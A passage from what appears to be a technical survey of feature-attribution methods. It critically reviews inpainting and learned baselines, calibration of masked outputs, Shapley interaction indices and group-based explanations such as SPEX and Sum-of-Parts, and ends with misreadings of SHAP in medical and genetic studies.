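*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model to fill the hidden part of an image with content that fits the rest, then searches for the regions whose replacement most changes the classifier's decision. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds an inpainter, a network trained to fill holes in photographs, to three existing methods, including LIME and the sliding grey square.

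The classifier gave one photograph a 0.832 probability of showing a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced this to 0.391, but greying out background regions with the car still in view reduced it to 0.003. Across 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out images, about a fifth of the predictions were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With inpainting instead of greying out, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

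Inpainting also hid objects better than blurring or grey filling did. Agarwal and Nguyen tested a classifier on 1,000 photographs of birds, and it was right 92.3% of the time. After they replaced the bird, accuracy fell to 26.4% with blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Noise removed the most evidence but produced the least natural images.

The attributions improved modestly. LIME's deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.136 to 0.117 (lower is better), and the other two methods also improved. The deletion test set pixels to zero instead of inpainting them, so the gain didn't come from using the same mask in the method and the test. LIME's maps also varied less between random seeds on average, though for images of birds and medium-sized objects the version that masks with grey was more stable. The inpainter took 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor,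 so inpainting LIME's 1,000 masked images takes over three minutes, and inpainting the 4,356 positions of the sliding patch takes about 15 minutes.

The main danger is that a generator can restore the evidence that the mask removed, for example by replacing a dog's snout with another snout. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution marks the snow, but when the test masks the snow, the generator paints more in its place. The classifier still predicts a husky, so the correct attribution looks wrong. Masking the dog instead can even strengthen the prediction, because the generator may fill that gap with snow too.

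Inpainters are also less suited to insertion tests, which keep the important part of an image and fill in the rest. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used the inpainter to fill in the background, it produced scenery containing feathers and beaks.

Even a perfect generator would change what the attribution measures, because filling a gap with content that fits the rest of the input is conditional filling. The method is therefore better suited to studying the data than to studying a particular classifier.

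### A baseline made for one model

Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that doesn't depend on the image and avoids the trade-off they had found between removing information and producing strange inputs. Most of the fixed baselines they tested made the network confidently predict some class when used to fill the whole image.

Their solution is to search for an image that the network treats as empty. Let $g(x)$ be the activations that enter the network's final layer. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The method fixes the strengths $r$ at their average over the dataset and searches for the phases $\varphi$ that minimise

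$$\bigl\|\,g\bigl(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. Fixing the strengths helps the result resemble a natural image. If $g$ is zero, the final layer outputs only its constant terms, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The baselines for nine ImageNet networks looked very different from one another, which supports the idea that no single colour is blank to every network.

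Picard and colleagues judged baselines by how far the class scores fall and by the distance from the nearest training image, which their insertion experiments also used. On these measures, this baseline offers a better compromise than the fixed ones. But both measures depend on the activations that the search pushes towards zero. An image with zero activations is no further from the training data than the smallest training activations are from zero, however odd it looks. The good results are therefore partly due to how the baseline is made.

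The baseline is also empty only when the whole image is used. A piece of it placed in a photograph has new edges and surroundings, and the network may respond to those. The search may also miss the best image, since the problem has many local minima.

### Random baselines and generated paths

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, even if they belong to a ski mask that the classifier has to recognise. Several recent methods use generators that turn random noise into pictures step by step. These methods find a noise image that corresponds to the photograph and follow the generator's curved path between the two.

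In November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, pointed out that these methods change the baseline and the path at once. To separate the two changes, they write any path from baseline $x'$ to input $x$ as

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x+\xi(t),\qquad \xi(0)=\xi(1)=0$$

The first two terms describe a straight line, and $\xi$ describes how the path bends away from it. The baseline determines the total to be divided, $f(x)-f(x')$. The bend can only move credit between features that interact. In the product $x_1x_2$, for example, a path that raises $x_1$ first gives all the credit to $x_2$.

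The justification for the paths in one flow-based method is optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. When movement is measured by squared distance, optimal transport moves every point in a straight line. The ideal version of the method is therefore ordinary Integrated Gradients with a particular baseline.

Kavak and Wachinger then removed one component at a time. They used photographs from ImageNet, a pet dataset and a flower dataset, with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer as classifiers. Each comparison in the table consists of 48 statistical tests over nine metrics. The cells show how many tests the simpler option won, how many found no difference, and how many it lost.

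| Simpler option and alternative | Flow-matching generator | Diffusion generator |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line or curved path, same endpoints | 10, 25, 13 | 33, 12, 3 |
| Noise from another photograph or from the same one | 16, 28, 4 | 17, 28, 3 |
| Straight line from fresh random noise or full generated path | 23, 20, 5 | 40, 8, 0 |

The evidence against curved paths comes mainly from the diffusion generator, since with flow matching the curved path won slightly more tests than the straight one. But fresh random noise, which needs no generator, matched or beat the full generated path in most tests with both generators.

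Their own method, Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, averages straight-line attributions over several such baselines:

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')$$

Each value in the baseline $x'$ comes from a normal distribution, clipped to the valid pixel range. With 16 baselines, the method ranked first of 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. The ranking excludes three methods that ran only on ResNet-50. One of them, Guided Grad-CAM, had higher average scores than this method on all three measures of whether the attribution finds the object. The average deletion score was 0.264 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, 0.136 for the flow-matching path, 0.127 for one random baseline and 0.090 for the average over 16.

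Averaging over 16 baselines takes 16 times as many gradient steps as a single path. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, Kavak and Wachinger used the same number of steps on 16 different paths from one random baseline. Averaging over baselines did better than this alternative in 40 of 48 tests and worse in one.

Five of the nine metrics, however, mask pixels with the dataset's average colour. The random baselines average to mid-grey, which is close to that colour. For a linear model, scores computed with a grey baseline give the best deletion order for a grey mask, so these metrics favour the random baselines over the black one. The 15 methods do not include Integrated Gradients with a plain grey baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gain over black comes from the randomness. The comparison with generated paths is fairer, because those paths also start from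 noise centred on grey.

Three more metrics measure whether high scores fall on the labelled object. Guided Backpropagation did well on these, although its maps hardly changed for a different class. The last metric tests for this by measuring how similar the maps for two classes are. The similarity was 0.400 with 16 random baselines and 0.612 with a black one (lower is better). This result doesn't depend on masking, though maps of pure noise would also score well.

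Kavak and Wachinger report that DiffIG, a generative method, trains its guidance on nearly the same insertion-minus-deletion score that its inventors use to evaluate it. It still keeps 96% to 99% of its best score with the guidance switched off. The experiments did not cover methods whose paths run through a generator's compressed representation of images instead of pixels.

### Fine-tuning a copy on random masks

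Another solution is to make masked inputs familiar to the model, as masked fine-tuning does for text. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, do this for a copy of the model and use the copy to test attributions. During fine-tuning, they remove up to a share $\beta$ of each input's $n$ elements at random. To test an explanation that marks the top $s$ elements, they remove a random selection of those, and the number they remove is

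$$\min(\alpha s,\;\beta n)$$

where $\alpha$ is the intended share of the marked elements. The cap $\beta n$ ensures that no test input is missing more than the copy saw in training. One copy serves every attribution method, whereas ROAR retrains for each. The copy also can't learn to infer the class from the shape of an explanation, because its training masks were random.

To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues added noise to an attribution in steps, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The table shows how well each test ranked the attributions from least to most noisy when removing the top features for a ResNet. The original signs are reversed here, so 1 is a perfect ranking and a negative value means noisier attributions tended to score better.

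| Attribution and data | Full removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing only part of the marked region, and fine-tuning makes a difference only in the third row. The negative values there may come from the shape of the masks. Grad-CAM marks compact regions, and adding noise scatters the removed pixels, which disrupts a CNN more.

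On film reviews and yes-or-no questions, full removal already recovered the order almost perfectly, so fine-tuning helped little. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a model's accuracy falls under random masking, and using the simpler scores if it falls slowly. But distinguishing an attribution from a noisy version of itself is easy, and a score that does so can still rank two different attribution methods in the wrong order.

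F-Fidelity can also estimate how many elements matter. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the elements fall into tiers whose members have equal influence, and the attribution ranks them correctly, the score rises with $s$ until the explanation includes the whole top tier. Beyond that, once the cap applies, the score falls because a fixed number of removals is spread over more elements, including less important ones.

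All these scores are computed on the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model, so an attribution that is correct for the original can score badly when features are redundant, as can also happen under ROAR. Deploying the fine-tuned model would avoid this mismatch.

Some remedies change a model's architecture but not its weights. A vision transformer can drop the tokens of masked patches, and Balasubramanian and Feizi modified CNNs to suppress the influence of masked regions. These changes require access to the model's code, and each works only for certain architectures.

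### Correcting the output

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues released in March 2026, corrects the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, without changing the network or the mask. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) had studied the related problem that models give unreliable probabilities for the altered inputs that explanation methods use. A common way to calibrate probabilities is to divide all logits by the same positive number. This changes a model's confidence but not its top class, so it can't correct a systematic shift towards "healthy".

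MCal uses a more flexible correction. If $z=f(x')$ is the list of $m$ logits for a masked input $x'$, the corrected logits are

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the logits and lets each class's logit affect the others, and $b$ shifts each class up or down. To fit them, MCal masks many inputs at random and minimises

$$L(W,b)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sum_{k}e^{R_k(f(x'))}-R_c(f(x'))\Bigr]$$

where $c$ is the class that the original model chose for the full input $x$. This is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the corrected output for the masked input gives class $c$ a high probability. The fit requires no true labels.

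The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex in the corrected logits, and subtracting one of those logits keeps it convex. The corrected logits are a linear function of $W$ and $b$ plus a constant, so the loss is also convex in $W$ and $b$. Adding the same amount to every corrected logit changes no probability, so many choices of $W$ and $b$ are equally good. Sridhar and colleagues' claim that training always reaches the same solution is therefore too strong.

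Once the outputs are available, each fit takes at most five seconds. The fit has only 20 parameters for a classifier with four classes, but about a million for one with 1,000 classes, where it may overfit. The paper suggests penalising large values or using a diagonal $W$ in such cases.

The correction has to depend on how much is masked. In the earlier example of a scan with 196 patches, the log-odds of "tumour" are 3 if the tumour is visible and $-3$ if it isn't, and each masked patch lowers them by 0.1. With 98 patches masked, adding 9.8 undoes the shift. With 20 masked, the shift is only 2, so adding 9.8 when the tumour is hidden would raise the log-odds from $-5$ to 4.8, wrongly indicating that a tumour is visible. MCal therefore fits a separate calibrator for each masking rate, in steps of one sixteenth for images and one tenth for text and tables.

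Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on medical data with a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for text and XGBoost for tables. The figures measure missingness bias, $D$, so lower is better.

| Data | Unmodified | Other filling | Fine-tuning | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
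| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0.003 |

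"Other filling" means using the average colour for images, deleting words for text, and using average values for tabular data. "Architecture" means attention masking for images and text, and XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values for tabular data.

MCal has the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, but the comparison favours it. It used a separate calibrator for each masking rate, while the fine-tuned model learned from inputs with about half their features masked. With a single calibrator, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning, though longer training could reverse this. Small differences may also be noise. For tables, the unmodified models and "other filling" both fill gaps with averages, yet their columns differ by up to 0.04.

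Minimizing the loss also nearly guarantees a low $D$. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each entry of $b$ is zero, so the average corrected probability of each class equals the share of full inputs that the model assigned to it. $D$ needn't be exactly zero, because it compares shares of top predictions instead of average probabilities. But a low value mainly shows that the fit worked, not that the attributions improved.

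The evidence on attributions is weaker. On the brain scans, the top features according to LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores with the corrected classifier. Removing those features also affected that classifier less, which the paper treats as a sign of robustness. But this also means lower comprehensiveness, which could count against the explanations. Both comparisons are between two different classifiers, so the scores may reflect how each one handles masked inputs rather than how good the explanations are.

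Sridhar and colleagues also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI, on selected exam questions. In a question about a drug's side effects, MCal raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and lowered that of "suprapubic". This makes the explanation more plausible to a doctor but doesn't show that the explanation is more faithful, and they call for further tests. MCal can't correct a closed model that doesn't return its logits.

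### Which model a corrected output explains

MCal keeps the original weights, and accuracy on full inputs stays about the same. The attributions describe the system in use if people deploy the corrected classifier, but if they deploy the original, the attributions also reflect an estimate of how that model would have answered without the mask.

In the scan example, suppose half of all scans show a tumour, the classifier is right about every full scan, and half of the patches are masked at random. The log-odds are then $-6.8$ when a tumour is visible, and $-12.8$ both for healthy scans and for scans whose tumour is masked. A third of the scans with log-odds of $-12.8$ have a tumour, so the best correction assigns all of these scans a tumour probability of one third. This number depends on how common tumours are in the data used to fit the calibrator, so the resulting attributions describe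 those data as well as the classifier.

The correction also has limited power to change a ranking. If a classifier outputs a single log-odds score, MCal multiplies it by one number and adds another. As long as the multiplier is positive, inputs with the same amount masked stay in the same order, so leave-one-out ranks the features as before. LIME and SHAP rankings can change more, because these methods combine inputs with different amounts masked. Since MCal receives only the logits, it can't recover information that the mask destroyed inside the network.

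The uncorrected output is the right one for some questions. If a hospital's scanner sometimes produces images with black strips, the classifier's shift towards "healthy" on those images is part of the deployed system's behaviour, and an explanation shouldn't correct for it.

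## Explanations that report groups and interactions

A list with one score per feature can't show that $b$ and $c$ matter only together in $2a+3bc$. One remedy is to report joint effects as well as individual ones. Another is to divide the features into groups and score each group as a unit.

### Scores for pairs

The pairwise Shapley interaction index measures how much more two features add together than separately, averaged over contexts:

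$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr)$$

The weights are those of the Shapley value with the pair treated as a single feature. For $b$ and $c$ in $2a+3bc$, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the bracket is $3-0-0+0=3$ without $a$ and $5-2-2+2=3$ with it. Each context has a weight of one half, so the index is 3. For $a$ and $b$, the bracket is zero with or without $c$, so the index is 0.

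Pair scores can distinguish $2a+3bc$ from the earlier function $g=0.5b+0.5c+2ab+2ac$, which has the same Shapley values. The pair scores for $g$ are 2 for $a$ and $b$, 2 for $a$ and $c$, and 0 for $b$ and $c$.

The index is not complete when listed next to the Shapley values, which already include shares of the joint effects. For $2a+3bc$ the combined list adds up to 8, although the output is only 5. Other indices avoid this double counting, but they disagree about effects that involve more than two features. The product $xyz$, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0, has only a three-way effect, so a list that stops at pairs has to put that effect somewhere else:

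| Index, up to pairs | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formulas behind these values. Shapley–Taylor leaves the individual effects unchanged and divides interactions among three or more features between the pairs. Faith-Shap fits the best approximation that uses only individual and pair terms, so it gives a negative score to features that can never lower the output.

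### Dividing the features into sets

In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) argue that the size of an interaction is a poor measure of what a set of features contributes. Suppose a film review contains both "bad" and "awful". Each word lowers the rating, but the second adds little to the first, so their interaction is positive. Readers would probably misunderstand a positive score for "bad, awful".

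Their method, Archipelago, instead scores a set $I$ by adding it to the baseline:

$$\phi(I)=v(I)-v(\varnothing)$$

In $2a+3bc$, this gives 2 to $a$ and 3 to the set of $b$ and $c$. In $a+4\max(b,c)$, it gives 1 and 4. These scores are complete and easy to read, but unlike the pair scores, 3 and $-4$, they don't show that $b$ and $c$ must both be present to contribute in the first function and can replace each other in the second.

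To find the sets, Archipelago computes the bracketed expression in the interaction index for every pair of features in two contexts, one with all other features present and one with all of them absent. It squares the two results, averages them, and merges the strongest pairs that share a feature. Because each pair is tested in only two contexts, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features.

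Testing for interactions in only two contexts can miss one that requires some features to be present and others absent. In $bc(1-p)(1-q)$, $b$ and $c$ raise the output only if $p$ and $q$ are both absent. With all four features at 1, the output is 0, the same as at the baseline. Archipelago finds the pairs $\{b,c\}$ and $\{p,q\}$ but no link between them, so it gives $\{b,c\}$ a score of 1 even though the output hasn't changed from the baseline. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are rare.

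In a test on functions of 40 features with known interactions, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly. The other methods did about as well as guessing on three of the four functions, but Tsang and colleagues had designed those functions around the contexts that Archipelago checks. On film reviews, Archipelago's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.74 for Integrated Gradients and 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor. These correlations are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. The comparison also favours Archipelago, which runs the model on each phrase alone, while Shapley–Taylor measures what the words add beyond their separate effects.

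Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, choose the sets by an explicit trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the partition $\Pi$ (a division of the features into non-overlapping sets) that minimises

$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}$$

where $v(\varnothing)=0$. The first term is the error from adding up the sets as if they were independent, and the second charges $\lambda$ for every pair of features in the same set. In $2a+3bc$, keeping all the features separate gives an error of $3^2=9$. Grouping $b$ with $c$ removes the error at a cost of $\lambda$, and putting all three features together costs $3\lambda$. iSHAP therefore groups $b$ with $c$ if $\lambda$ is below 9.

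Ten features can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, so iSHAP first narrows the search. It measures each pair's joint effect in random contexts and links the pair if the average differs significantly from zero in a t-test. Only features connected by links can share a set. iSHAP then tries every remaining partition or, for larger problems, repeatedly merges the two sets that improve the objective most. Finally, it computes Shapley values, treating each set as a single player.

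Xu and colleagues tested how well the explanations predict a model's output for mixtures of two real records. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an $R^2$ of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, LIME and a method that scores every subset of features, NSHAP. The exact search handled up to 32 features within an hour, and the faster version handled hundreds.

Xu and colleagues also explained a random forest's prediction that a 55-year-old Covid patient with hypertension and diabetes would survive. SHAP gave hypertension a positive score of 7.1 percentage points, although it is a known risk factor. NSHAP took 30 minutes and returned 2,516 terms, while iSHAP took less than a second and returned six sets of features. The set containing age, hypertension and diabetes added 28.8 points, 18.6 of them from the interaction. They explain that the two conditions reduce predicted survival much less at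 55 than in the older patients who make up most of the data.

Errors can cancel in iSHAP's objective, which can hide interactions. For $3bc-3pq$ with all features at 1, the output is zero and each feature alone adds zero. Keeping every feature separate then has no error and no penalty, so iSHAP reports no interactions for any positive $\lambda$. Non-overlapping sets also can't represent the interactions in $g$, where $a$ interacts with both $b$ and $c$ but $b$ and $c$ don't interact with each other. Archipelago merges all three into one set with a score of 5.

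### Recovering the rules of a formal language

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested interaction methods on small networks that had learned artificial languages. One language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. They trained a network to distinguish valid strings from strings with one wrong bracket, until it was 100% accurate on training and test data. A network this accurate has very probably learned the nesting rule, so the interaction between an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it should be strong.

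The score is the rank of that interaction among all the bracket's interactions, scaled so that 1 is the highest and random scores average about 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema then repeated the test on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. This time they checked each word's interaction with its parent in a grammatical parse, such as the verb that a noun depends on.

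| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, types swapped | Brackets, fitting values | RoBERTa, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking both features | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | – | 0.58 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – |

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice to measure how one feature's attribution depends on another feature. "Fitting values" come from valid strings that agree with the remaining brackets, which is conditional filling.

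The choice of stand-in mattered more than the choice between the first three methods. Swapping the bracket types turns "(" into "[" and ")" into "]". Replacing one bracket then makes the string invalid, while replacing it together with its partner keeps the string valid, so partners are easier to identify. But designing such a stand-in requires knowing the rule. In a simpler language, where the first two symbols must match, Archipelago scored 0.24 with stand-ins from valid strings and 1.00 with stand-ins from corrupted ones.

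A method could also reflect the network correctly but fail the test because it doesn't rank the partners first. A single error makes the whole string invalid, so any bracket can interact with any other.

Results on brackets didn't predict those on English. Replacing brackets with zeros worked poorly, but zeros gave the two Shapley indices their best results on RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that success on small models may not carry over to large ones, though they add that RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical links than expected. They limited the English sentences to 14 tokens because computing these indices exactly requires evaluating every subset of the tokens.

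### Scaling to long prompts

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 8 trillion sets of five. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) calls exhaustive analysis computationally infeasible for this reason. One solution is to use fewer features. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, typically divides the important text into fewer than ten segments, which have at most 512 subsets. Calculating the interactions takes 30 to 50 seconds per input, but they explain only the first token of the response.

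SPEX keeps single words as features and searches for the large interactions without listing all the possible ones. It writes the output as a sum of terms whose signs depend on which features are present:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

The numbers $F(T)$ are Fourier coefficients. For $2a+3bc$, the only nonzero ones are 1.75 for the empty set, $-1$ for $a$, $-0.75$ each for $b$ and $c$, and 0.75 for $b$ and $c$ together. SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that those few involve only a handful of features. It then works as follows:

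1. Run the model on a structured collection of masks. The outputs reveal sums of coefficients, and most of these sums should contain at most one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with certain features switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its features.
3. Use the pattern of sign changes to identify the features. The pattern is a codeword from an error-correcting code, so the method can tolerate some noise from small coefficients.
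4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look for more.

With its standard settings, SPEX needs 39,168 runs of the model for texts of 467 to 973 words. An 11-word text has only 2,048 subsets of words, but SPEX would need 16,128 runs for it, so the method makes sense only for longer inputs. Kang and colleagues measured how well SPEX predicts the model's outputs for new random masks. They used a small classifier for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. "All pairs" is Faith-Banzhaf, an index that fits every individual and pair effect.

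| Input | SPEX | LIME | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

The figures are $R^2$ values, and a dash means that fitting all pairs required too much computation. Pairs alone do nearly as well as SPEX where fitting them is feasible, and slightly better on HotpotQA.

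These values measure how well SPEX describes the model's response to texts with about half of the words or sentences randomly removed. SHAP did badly on this measure, with an $R^2$ of $-17.31$ on the longest reviews, but it is meant to divide up the output for the full text, not to predict outputs for random masks.

In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, a remark about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Deleting that sentence, which left an ordinary prompt with no mask tokens, raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports the explanation, but it is a single example.

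*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold. It runs the model on random masks, fits boosted decision trees to the outputs, and reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Computing time fell less, about threefold for the film-review classifier and fivefold for a larger model that matches images with captions.

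ProxySPEX relies on large interactions being hierarchical. For each large coefficient, Butler and colleagues dropped one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set also had a large coefficient. On average, more than 80% did. This is partly because of the Fourier form, in which even $3bc$ has coefficients for $b$ and $c$ alone, though neither feature has an effect on its own. ProxySPEX's trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten random five-way terms with no smaller terms.

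ProxySHAP, the method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), also fits trees but computes the chosen interaction index directly from the trees. This avoids converting Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as $4^k$ for trees of depth $k$. As ProxySPEX keeps more coefficients, its results approach ProxySHAP's, but it needs much more computation.

All three methods learn from masked inputs, so any missingness bias also affects the interactions they report. Masking is less of a problem when the aim is to remove part of a model permanently, because the masked model is then the one people would use. Butler and colleagues used 5,000 random masks to decide which of the 96 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B to remove. The pruned model answered more history questions correctly when ProxySPEX chose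 the heads than when an additive model did.

The results can still be hard to read. SPEX found an average of 82 nonzero terms for the longest reviews and 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single-feature scores and call for better ways to display them.

### Models that add up groups

Sum-of-Parts, the model that You and colleagues built in response to their bounds on single-feature scores, makes each prediction by adding the contributions of groups:

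$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,h(g_i\odot x)$$

An attention module takes the whole input and selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the features. The mask $g_i$ keeps the features in group $i$ and sets the rest to zero. An existing network $h$ makes a prediction from each group separately. A second attention module assigns the weights $c_i$, many of which can be zero. Training adjusts only the two attention modules and needs no labels for the groups.

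The sum is exact, but the model is less accurate than the network it starts from. On ImageNet photographs, the error rate rose from 9.7% to 26.7%, compared with 30.6% when keeping only the top 20% of features according to SHAP. On a reading task, it rose from 31.8% to 36.6%, and a single group chosen by RISE gave the same error rate. On the photographs, five groups did about as well as 20, and using five would cut the computation to about a quarter.

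Since the first module receives the whole image, the groups it selects could encode the class, as the selected pixels do in L2X. To check this, You et al. trained a CNN to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for masks from one gradient-based method. A different classifier might still detect class information that this one missed.

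Sum-of-Parts also depends on masking, and $h$ was not trained on images with most patches set to zero. Because the model adds up the outputs for masked inputs to make its prediction, missingness bias affects the prediction itself and can lower accuracy, which is easy to measure. SPEX and Archipelago instead explain a prediction that an existing model made from the full input, so the bias can distort the explanation without changing the prediction.

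An exact sum over groups doesn't show what happens within each group. A group can cover a fifth of an image, and $h$ can combine its patches in any way. Interaction scores are more detailed and apply to a model already in use, but they only approximate its behaviour. They can also require thousands of model runs per input, whereas Sum-of-Parts needs at most 20 group predictions.

You et al. also worked with cosmologists to apply Sum-of-Parts to maps of matter in simulated universes. From each map, the model estimates the average density of matter and how unevenly it is spread. For density, groups that covered voids, which are large regions with little matter, had an average weight of 50.7%, compared with 34.0% for groups that covered dense clusters. Earlier research had also found that voids matter most. However, the squared error of Sum-of-Parts was almost three times that of the original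 network (0.025 against 0.009), so the original may use information that these groups miss.

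## How people use attributions, and what user studies found

The faults described so far matter in practice only if they change what people conclude. In two research projects, much depended on a single reading of SHAP or Shapley values.

### Reading Shapley values in medicine and genetics

The clinical-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero as having no effect on the hazard ratio. Their theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires features with more than two values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The inference can still fail, because effects with opposite signs can cancel, as they do in exclusive-or. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.8 with both or neither of two criteria and 0.7 with either one alone. Both Shapley values are zero, but dropping one criterion from a trial that uses both would change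 the ratio from 0.8 to 0.7.

If a criterion's effect never changes sign, a Shapley value of exactly zero means it has no effect. But a value close to zero can accompany a larger effect. With ten criteria, the effect of dropping one from the full set has a weight of only a tenth in its Shapley value, so a value of 0.01 is compatible with an effect of 0.1. Comparing the hazard ratio with and without the criterion measures that effect directly, and computing an exact Shapley value already requires both ratios.

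Segura Abá, Izquierdo and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive models of the genetic bases underlying budding yeast fitness*, used SHAP values to decide which data to analyse next. They trained random forests to predict how well 750 yeast strains grow under 35 conditions. To look for interactions under benomyl, a fungicide, they took genes already known to affect growth in its presence and kept, for each gene, the variant with the highest average absolute SHAP value. This reduced 118,382 single-letter DNA variants to 370. They then trained new models on those 370 and estimated the interactions.

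This step assumes that a gene's highest-scoring variant is also the one involved in its interactions. Suppose one variant adds 0.2 on its own, and another variant of the same gene adds 0.3 only when a variant of a second gene is also present. Their Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.15, so the rule keeps the first variant and discards the second before anyone looks for its interaction. The rule is safer if the variants of a gene are almost always inherited together, because any of them can then represent the gene.

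The analysis returned 69,486 pairs of interacting genes. The 386 known benomyl genes form only 74,305 pairs, so the list contains over 90% of all possible pairs, and it means little that earlier experiments had confirmed 6,358 of the listed pairs. Known interactions were not significantly more common near the top of the list. The selection rule may not be the cause, since the benomyl experiments used a laboratory strain and about a seventeenth of the concentration.

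Doctors can make similar mistakes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees a patient's SHAP value for age and assumes that similar patients of about the same age have similar values. This is true if the model is additive, but in other models the value for age can also depend on the patient's other features.

### Choosing between methods that disagree

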